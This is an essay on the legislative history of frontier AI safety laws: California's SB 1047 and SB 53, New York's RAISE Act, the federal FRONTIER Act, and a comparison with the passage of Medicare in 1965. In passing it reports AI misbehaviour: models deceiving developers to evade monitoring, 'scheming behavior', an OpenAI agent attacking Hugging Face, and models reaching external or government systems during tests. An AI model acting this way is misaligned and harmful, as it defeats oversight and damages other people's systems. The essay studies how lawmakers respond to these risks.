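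SB 1047 and SB 53 define reportable incidents differently. Suppose someone steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody has been hurt. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft is a critical safety incident, which the developer must report, only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 does require a report, even without injuries, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

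### Auditors without a duty to hire them

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of them, SB 813, said it "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel, according to his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The release calls the new system voluntary.

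SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a way of designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. They can be paid by the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California.

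Earlier versions of McNerney's bill were more ambitious. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes an early version that would have let private bodies certify AI systems, which could have helped protect developers against lawsuits. A later draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law has neither. A court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but the audit doesn't decide the case. This gives developers some reason to pay for an audit, though much less than legal protection would have.

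The other law, AB 1405 by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must first join a public register. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't assess their own work, and the people doing an audit can't have held a relevant job at the company in the previous twelve months. Auditors must also keep their records for ten years.

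AB 1405 briefly looked like a failed bill when a Senate committee stopped it on 29 August 2025, as FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows. California's legislative sessions last two years, so Bauer-Kahan could revive it in 2026 under the same number. The revised bill starts two years later than the draft. The draft had also barred auditors from working for a company within twelve months of auditing it, but the law only stops them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

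Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act restores SB 1047's audit requirement, so in 2029 a frontier developer will be able to refuse every audit without breaking either law. SB 53 adds slight pressure by requiring large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, but a developer can lawfully report that outside evaluators did very little.

Even so, the new laws address a problem that SB 1047 would have created. Its audits were to start on 1 January 2026, but the state had until 1 January 2027 to issue the rules for them, so developers could have spent a year paying for audits before the rules existed. California is now setting standards for auditors first, and a future legislature could add a duty to be audited in a sentence or two. SB 813 and AB 1405 would then have made SB 1047's idea easier to carry out. Without that duty, few companies will have to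 hire the auditors that California regulates.

### New York copies both California bills

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still unfinished. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it. Much of the text the legislature passed, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), resembles SB 1047.

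The RAISE Act used the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million, and the same term, "safety and security protocol". It also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bills match most closely in their lists of safety incidents. Both list the same four kinds in the same order, and both describe the second as "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. The two bills are very unlikely to have arrived at that wording independently. The RAISE Act's maximum penalties, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, also equal 10 and 30 percent of the $100 million threshold, though this could be a coincidence.

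The RAISE Act left out SB 1047's yearly audits, shutdown capability and rules for computing clusters. It was still much stricter than SB 53, which California passed that September.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators soon pass an agreed revision, known as a chapter amendment. In California, getting such changes might have taken a veto and another year. On the day of the signing, the bill's sponsors warned in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that "the policy window to address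 severe risks may close soon".

Gounardes introduced the revision on 8 January 2026. The Senate passed it 58–1 that month, the Assembly followed in March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The revision repealed the entire original article and replaced it. In the bill as introduced (New York State Senate, 2026), the ten topics of the safety framework, the contents of the transparency report and most of the definitions come almost word for word from SB 53. The revision drops the broad list of incidents copied from SB 1047 and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

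New York also adopted part of California's legislative findings, which don't require anyone to do anything. The findings in SB 1047, which was vetoed, included the hope that AI would improve "wildfire forecasting and prevention" and "push the bounds of human creativity and capacity". SB 53 repeated both phrases, and so does New York's revision, with "Californians" changed to "New Yorkers".

The reporting deadline that survived in New York's law is more useful. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. SB 1047 contained the same deadline and phrase, the original RAISE Act included both, and both survived its rewriting. The matching phrase makes SB 1047 the more likely source, though New York might have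 chosen 72 hours anyway because it is a common limit in rules on data breaches. New York also adopted SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, so the deadline will apply to rather few events.

New York also departed from SB 53 by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten topics, and by creating an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers will have to file disclosure statements with the office and pay its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's powers to make rules and enforce the law as broad. California has no equivalent. The office is closer to the regulator that SB 1047 would have created than anything in SB 53 is, although New York may have chosen the department for its experience with banks and insurers rather than because of SB 1047.

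### Would these laws exist without SB 1047?

The evidence that SB 1047 led to SB 53 is much stronger than the evidence that Truman's plan led to Medicare. SB 53 had the same author as SB 1047, some of the same text, and two of its three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action. The sponsors' statement on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), said their supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation. They had a new bill within four months.

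SB 1047 contributed some of SB 53's content directly, and its veto prompted the expert report that shaped much of the rest. Most of SB 53's new duties match the report's recommendations, which somewhat weakens the case for crediting the failed bill. But Newsom announced the expert group as part of his response to SB 1047. He had ordered studies of AI in 2023, so he might have asked for a similar report at some point without the bill, but probably not that autumn.

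A transparency law had other possible sources. Companies had published frameworks, and the European Union was working on rules for the same models. California would probably have required some disclosure by now even if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047. It is much less likely that it would have done so by September 2025, or that the law would have included a public computing cluster.

In New York, the original RAISE Act borrowed a good deal from SB 1047, but most of the law that takes effect in 2027 came from SB 53. Without the California bills, New York's legislators could still have written their own bill, but Hochul would have had no enacted law from another large state to offer as a replacement. She might have vetoed the bill or asked for something different. Cairney described this kind of borrowing between governments.

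The link between SB 1047 and the 2026 auditor laws is weaker. McNerney credited the governor's panel. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025) shows that Wiener was a co-author of an early version of AB 1405, but the bill shares little with SB 1047 beyond the idea of independent auditors.

These cases resemble the redrafting of the hospital insurance bills between 1961 and 1965 more than the long route from Truman's plan to Medicare. The people who wrote SB 1047 were still involved, and the governor who had rejected it told them roughly what he would accept. Reviving a federal bill would be harder if its sponsor had retired and its opponents had never said what would satisfy them.

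### A workable law, or the loss of what mattered

When Newsom signed SB 53, he said it struck the balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive, as The Hill reported. On this view, the veto improved the law. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care before anyone had much experience of what that meant for a frontier model, and to pass audits before the state had written the rules. SB 53 requires practices that the leading companies already knew how to carry out. It also lets the state penalize a company for failing to publish or report even if no harm has occurred, which SB 1047's percentage penalties would not have allowed. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and within six months New York had adopted most of it.

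A supporter of SB 1047 could accept all this and still think California gave up the parts that would have changed what companies do. The duty of care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the independent audit might have forced a developer to delay or redesign a model, and SB 53 has none of them. Under SB 53, a developer can publish an alarming assessment of its own model and release the model the same day, provided its framework allows the release. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener calling the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", and the law he got a year later didn't reverse most of that setback.

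The supporter is right about what the two bills contain, but is really objecting to the veto. Newsom would be governor until January 2027, so Wiener's realistic options in 2025 were a bill Newsom would sign or no law. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so developers can still be sued for negligence under California's general law if their models cause harm. But it doesn't give the state the power SB 1047 would have given it to enforce a duty of care before harm occurs.

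SB 53 could also make a stronger law easier or harder to pass. Opponents of Medicare hoped the Kerr-Mills Act would prevent it, but the Act's poor results strengthened the case for Medicare. SB 53 will produce similar evidence. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents and whistleblower reports it receives, and recommend changes to the law's definitions. If the summaries show that companies disclose serious risks and carry on regardless, the next legislator to propose an audit or liability bill will have a better argument than Wiener had in 2024. If companies report almost nothing, their lobbyists will say that disclosure is enough, and the law's narrow definition of an incident will make that claim hard to disprove.

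## Congress: the unpassed federal drafts of 2023 to 2026

Congress has enacted no frontier AI safety law, but its members and outside groups have written many drafts. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Some of its wording goes back to California's vetoed SB 1047. It will also fail unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027.

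### From licences to tests, 2023–25

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law but no statutory text. The framework would have required companies that built advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from a new independent body, which could audit them. To keep the licence, they would have had to test models before release and report serious failures.

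In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a full model bill along similar lines called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. Developers of systems in the upper tiers would have needed to get a permit from a new federal agency before training began and to show that the system was safe. The agency would also have tracked advanced chips and had emergency powers to halt dangerous work. No member of Congress introduced the bill.

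Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill in December 2024 that would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) would also have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model at least every two years. Congress had only a few weeks left and Romney was retiring, so the sponsors presumably wanted to leave a text for others to use. The bill lapsed on 3 January 2025.

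In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which called for government testing instead of the licence they had proposed earlier. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to start testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some of the tests would be classified. Officials would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as a loss of control, a foreign adversary turning the model into a weapon, or "scheming behavior" by the model. The results would help the government develop options for managing the risks.

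A developer could not deploy a model without taking part, but the bill sets no minimum score for the model. The version introduced in the U.S. Senate defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, which includes an open-source release, so a company could apparently keep using an untested model internally.

### One text, two versions in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

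In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state AI laws. Obernolte had also backed the failed 2025 moratorium on those laws, which would have replaced them with almost nothing. Trahan accepted broad preemption, and Obernolte accepted transparency rules and audits in return. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

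Most of the draft's 45 sections concern subjects other than frontier AI. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists grants for AI education, a recurring prize for labour-market forecasts, and a review of liquid cooling for data centres. Seven weeks later, the sponsors took out the frontier rules, revised them, and introduced them alone as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* names the bill's three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

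The table compares the June draft, as its sponsors summarised it, with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Discussion draft, 4 June | H.R. 9925, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heavier duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Over three years, "large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI; "very large": $5 billion and $10 billion |
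| Audits | Federally licensed auditors check that a company follows its safety framework and that the framework is adequate | Large developers: a yearly audit of whether they follow the framework. Very large ones: also a licensed auditor's report on its adequacy, at least every six months |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency |
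| Ordinary penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Orders to stop | None | Emergency orders, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison for wilful violations |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | None |
| Federal office | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year for 2027–29 | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; no money authorised |
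| State laws | Preempts laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Preempts duties on developers in three areas, with no end date |

The June draft used the same revenue test as SB 53, so a well-funded start-up with few sales could again avoid most of the duties. H.R. 9925 also counts spending, and requires anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model to report incidents and publish a transparency report. But a company with revenue below $50 million is still exempt from the framework and audit requirements, however much it spends.

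*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This could become a problem if better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power.

In June, a single review covered both of the auditor's tasks, and Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* calls it an "audit and assessment". H.R. 9925 separates the two. In the yearly audit, the auditor checks only whether a developer has kept its own promises. The assessment determines whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

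Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, or 100 deaths on average. If the auditor also expects the model to save 500 lives by speeding up medical research, the benefits are larger and the model could pass. No one can estimate such numbers with much confidence, so the auditor would have a lot of discretion.

An auditor who finds a weakness recommends corrective action. The developer then has 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor has seven more to give an opinion on it. The developer must include that opinion in a report to the Under Secretary. No clause clearly requires the developer to carry out the recommendation, although Bullock had criticised the June draft for the same gap. Federal regulations would have to cover the "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear from the bill whether the developer or the auditor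 would have to act.

### How the government could stop a model

The emergency orders are the largest addition to the June draft. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
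2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary, who must show that adequate evidence supports the order, has 30 days from the request to decide.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

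Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final order, except on a constitutional claim. A company could therefore lose the use of its best model for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. The provisional order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

The 2024 model bill would have required a developer to persuade the government that a system was safe before training it. H.R. 9925 would instead leave it to the government to find the danger. A very large developer's auditor would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but smaller developers would need no such auditor. To learn of risks at those developers, the Secretary would depend mainly on incident reports, the yearly audits of large developers, and tips from the public. The bill gives officials no general power to inspect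 a developer or demand its documents.

These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used a different power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model, and that the company got no due process. Under H.R. 9925 Anthropic would have received written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date. But the requirement to use these orders applies only to restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so a future administration could try to avoid it by giving a different reason.

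### Which state laws would go

The June draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Some commentators thought this covered only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Bullock doubted that a court would read it so narrowly. Trahan's office also expected the draft to reach further. According to ArcaMax, a document the office released also listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks.

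H.R. 9925 limits preemption to three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets. AB 2013 would probably survive, since it concerns training data in general. SB 53's whistleblower protections should also survive because they fall outside the three areas. Most of California's AB 1405 might survive too, because it regulates auditors and H.R. 9925 preempts only duties on developers.

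The narrower clause is also permanent, and it would take effect before most of the federal rules did. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Very large developers would have longer for the assessments, because their year would begin only after the Under Secretary had written the licensing rules, which would be due within 180 days, and licensed an auditor. If preemption ended SB 53's framework duty on the day of enactment, no law would require a framework for about a year.

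The bill might not end the duties California enacted in 2025, because its ban covers laws that impose "new substantive obligations" and it doesn't define "new". California could argue that those duties are not new. The sponsors plainly intend the ban to cover them, but a court would start from the text.

### Where the wording came from

The clearest borrowing is from California's SB 53. Bullock reports that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from that law, and much of the wording is still in H.R. 9925. Both SB 53 and H.R. 9925 set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Both also list the same four crimes that a model might commit without human oversight, including "theft by false pretense".

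H.R. 9925 lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, in the same order, but drops SB 53's condition that stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt. This change brings the federal bill closer to SB 1047.

The reporting deadline can be traced more directly to the vetoed bill, SB 1047. The June draft used SB 53's 15 days, but H.R. 9925 gives developers 72 hours from when they learn "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Both the phrase and the 72-hour deadline were in SB 1047, and New York kept them when it rewrote the RAISE Act. The federal drafters most likely took them from New York's law.

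The yearly audit in H.R. 9925 has a similar history. It can't come from SB 53, which has no audit duty. Bullock quotes Illinois's law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as requiring auditors with "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", and H.R. 9925 uses the same words. But some of what the auditor must report dates back to SB 1047, which required a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of ...", and the lead auditor's signature. H.R. 9925 requires both in nearly identical language. So the audit that Senator Wiener gave up in California is now in a federal bill, perhaps by way of Illinois.

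The registration rules in H.R. 9925 may come from New York. The bill would require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee to cover the registry's cost, and New York's law has similar requirements. The June summary lists none of these.

Other resemblances are weaker evidence:

- *The 10^26 threshold* is in SB 1047, SB 53, the Risk Evaluation Act and both 2026 texts. But President Biden's executive order on AI had already used it in October 2023, so all of them could have taken it from there.
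- *Stopping a dangerous model* was also an aim of SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability and banned unreasonably risky releases. The emergency orders share the aim, but their mechanism and wording are different.
- *"Independent verification organization"*, the bill's name for a licensed auditor, is also the term in California's SB 813. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of oversight, may be the common source.
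- *The division between federal and state power* matches a model statute by Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House. His draft sets national rules for developers and leaves the states their power over how people use AI. Obernolte and Trahan could easily have arrived at the same division without him.

H.R. 9925 would probably have been somewhat different without SB 1047. The deadline might have stayed at 15 days, and the drafters would have needed another model for the yearly audit report. They would still have included audits, since the June draft already had them in a different form. So far SB 1047 has affected only the text of a pending bill. If Congress passes H.R. 9925, it will be a successor statute to SB 1047, though SB 53 will have contributed more to it.

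### Supporters and critics

Rep. Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable comments, within a week of the introduction of H.R. 9925. A sponsor's selection will not include opponents, but several of the supporters had reservations. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed and thought passing it would be hard. In early July he had written that the June draft would do more harm than good because of its preemption. Encode, which had sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the new bill a step in the right direction with important issues remaining. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

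Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for regulating only a handful of companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, made the same point when he introduced it.

The best argument for a federal law is probably about expertise, which Bullock made in defence of the June draft. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to handle it, and it can't build a competent regulator in a few months. State governments have far fewer specialists. His example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. California can do little about this, but a federal regulator could set a minimum standard.

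He also worries about who pays the auditors. Under Illinois's law, AI companies choose and pay them, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. The federal drafts address this with licences that the government can revoke. But H.R. 9925 also protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Auditors might refuse the work without some such protection, since a single failure could bankrupt them. Still, the protection removes one reason for auditors to be careful and leaves the threat of losing their licence as the main one.

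Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, was more critical. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption of state safeguards and complains that whistleblowers have no avenue to report violations. The second complaint is slightly overstated, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But the bill would not protect an employee who did so from being fired. The June draft protected only people who reported violations of federal law. Bullock considered this too narrow, and the sponsors removed the protection instead of widening it.

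The new regulator also looks weak. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill authorises no budget beyond the registration fees, which would pay only for the registry. Bullock had already noted that Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, was generally sceptical of AI safety concerns. A statute could still be useful under an uninterested Secretary, because a later Secretary could use its powers without waiting for Congress.

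After an OpenAI agent attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, asked for a September markup and for the bill to add rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### The November revision and the other drafts

On 19 November Trahan summarized an updated FRONTIER Act in a release carried by Targeted News Service and promised that the full text would follow. The House committees still have the July text. To replace it, Trahan would have to introduce a new bill or get a committee to adopt her version as an amendment. With so little of the session left, the revision is probably more useful as preparation for the next Congress.

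Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have outlined a SAFE AI Act. As with the Hawley-Blumenthal framework of 2023, a later drafter could reuse the design but would have no statutory text to copy.

Several other proposals address some of the same issues. A House Science Committee (2026) text dated 16 June would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department. Its name is almost the same as that of the office in the June discussion draft. Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty of care for developers that resembles SB 1047's, but hers concerns foreseeable harm to users. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed in October to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee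 published a framework on catastrophic risks the same day.

The next table shows which ideas have lasted.

| Idea | Drafts of 2023–25 | Drafts of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal office | A new body or agency; Commerce; the Energy Department | Commerce | Recurs, in different places |
| Outside checks | Audits of licensed companies; government tests | Private auditors, some of them federally licensed | Recurs, with more of the work in private hands |
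| Incident reports | A condition of the licence in the 2023 framework | A separate duty, due in 15 days and then in 72 hours | Recurs, and has become stricter |
| Licence before training | In the 2023 framework and the 2024 model bill | Neither version of the Obernolte-Trahan text; H.R. 9925 requires only a disclosure statement | Vanished from the main bill |
| Power to stop a model | By refusing a licence, or in an emergency | Emergency orders in H.R. 9925 | Returned in July 2026 |
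| Preemption | Not in the 2023 framework | In both versions | New |

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would still license models by requiring approval before release, but the main bill would now license auditors instead. Licensing auditors is easier to defend politically because no product has to wait for a licence.

### What lapses on 3 January

H.R. 9925 was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action in early September. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. Obernolte, Trahan and eight other members asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, in a letter quoted in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push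 for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Talks stalled in September, and by early December neither H.R. 9925 nor the Risk Evaluation Act had passed either chamber.

Unless they become law first, both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 and lose their numbers, lists of sponsors and places in committee. This deadline does not apply to the 2023 framework, the 2024 model bill, the June discussion draft or the SAFE AI outline because nobody introduced them. It will not apply to Trahan's update either if she waits until the new Congress to introduce it.

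## When a window opens: 1965 and 2026 compared

Medicare passed in 1965, under a president who had made it his first priority, largely because the 1964 election ended one House committee's obstruction of the bill. In September 2026 Congress had several AI safety bills to choose from, and there was alarming news about AI almost every day, but the president and the Speaker of the House opposed binding rules, and nothing passed. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections that November, but the same president remained in office.

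### The election of 1964

On 3 November 1964 Lyndon Johnson beat Barry Goldwater with 61 percent of the vote. The Democrats went from 258 to 295 seats in the House and from 66 to 68 in the Senate. The U.S. Senate's *Medicare Signed into Law* says Johnson's "long coattails", meaning the help his popularity gave other Democratic candidates, increased support for Medicare in both chambers.

The two extra senators made little difference, since the Senate had already approved hospital insurance in September 1964. The House was the obstacle, and its new members may well have decided the matter. In April 1965 the motion to send Mills's bill back to committee failed by only 45 votes, so it would have passed if 23 members had switched sides. The Democrats had just gained 37 seats, and nearly all the Republicans voted for the motion. The much wider margin on passage makes the bill look safer than it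 was, because members who have failed to stop a popular bill often vote for it.

The election mattered even more inside the Ways and Means Committee, which had 25 members. By custom, the parties divide its seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the House. Before the election the Democrats had 15 seats and the Republicans 10, but some southern Democrats sided with the Republicans on health insurance, so Kennedy's supporters counted only ten votes in 1961. After the election the ratio was 17 to 8, and the Democrats who joined the committee supported Medicare, which gave the bill the 13 votes it needed.

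Wilbur Mills, the chairman, had blocked the bill in October 1964. He changed his position within weeks of the election, which suggests that he had counted the votes. The committee could probably have passed a bill without him, and by taking charge of it he got to decide what was in it. The 1965 law's separate hospital tax also dealt with his long-held worry that hospital costs, which rose faster than wages, would reduce the money for pensions, but he could have asked for that tax in any earlier year.

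Other opponents kept their posts but lost their power to stop the bill. Harry Byrd, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, still opposed it. In January 1965, the House changed its rules so that the Speaker could bring up a bill the Rules Committee had held for 21 days. That committee had often kept bills from the floor after another committee had approved them.

Johnson put Medicare ahead of everything else. His allies introduced the bill as H.R. 1 in the House and S. 1 in the Senate, and he sent a message on health on 7 January, three days after Congress convened. He had reason to hurry, since a president's party usually loses seats in the midterms. In November 1966 the Democrats lost 47 seats in the House, more than they had gained in 1964.

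### Three weeks in September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. A day later, Anthropic announced that one of its models had reached external computer systems during a cybersecurity test, the fourth such incident it had reported. OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures that month. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had got into or probed American and Australian government websites.

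The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for slower development, and other current and former employees of both companies spoke publicly about their fears. Every element of Kingdon's problem stream was present. Members of Congress were talking about AI and could point to recent events.

They also had drafts. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill on government testing a year earlier, and in mid-September they asked congressional leaders for a vote on it. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront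 a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

Congress had very little time because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would run past the election. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had already indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before it left. He said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, although none of the main bills proposed one, and Sanders's ban on superintelligence came closest.

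President Trump was more hostile. On 14 September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies.

### Two requests for unanimous consent

With no vote scheduled on any bill, two senators asked the Senate to pass theirs by unanimous consent.

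Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, went first, on 16 September. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The company would have controlled the switch, whereas the Lieu-Moran bill would have let the government order its use. Kennedy thought his was the only AI bill with a chance in the near term. He told Everett and Gold that passing any larger one "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably during the lame duck session too.

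Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he thought the requirement was so open-ended that it could reach search engines and medical software, and that he asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for "drug prescription analysis". Drafters usually answer this objection with a threshold based on computing power. That would exempt most medical software, although a growing share of it probably runs on someone else's frontier model. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy declined because he thought another study would only cause delay.

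Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried on 29 September with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which didn't yet have a number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, which would set enforceable technical standards and security controls
- access for the board to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release
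- a safety plan from each frontier developer
- incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security

Warner told the Senate that he had "pared down" the bill as far as possible. That is true of the incident reports, since California already requires most of them within 15 days, but less true of the board. The board would write binding technical standards and see every model six weeks before release, giving it more power over ordinary releases than the office in the FRONTIER Act, which relies mainly on outside auditors.

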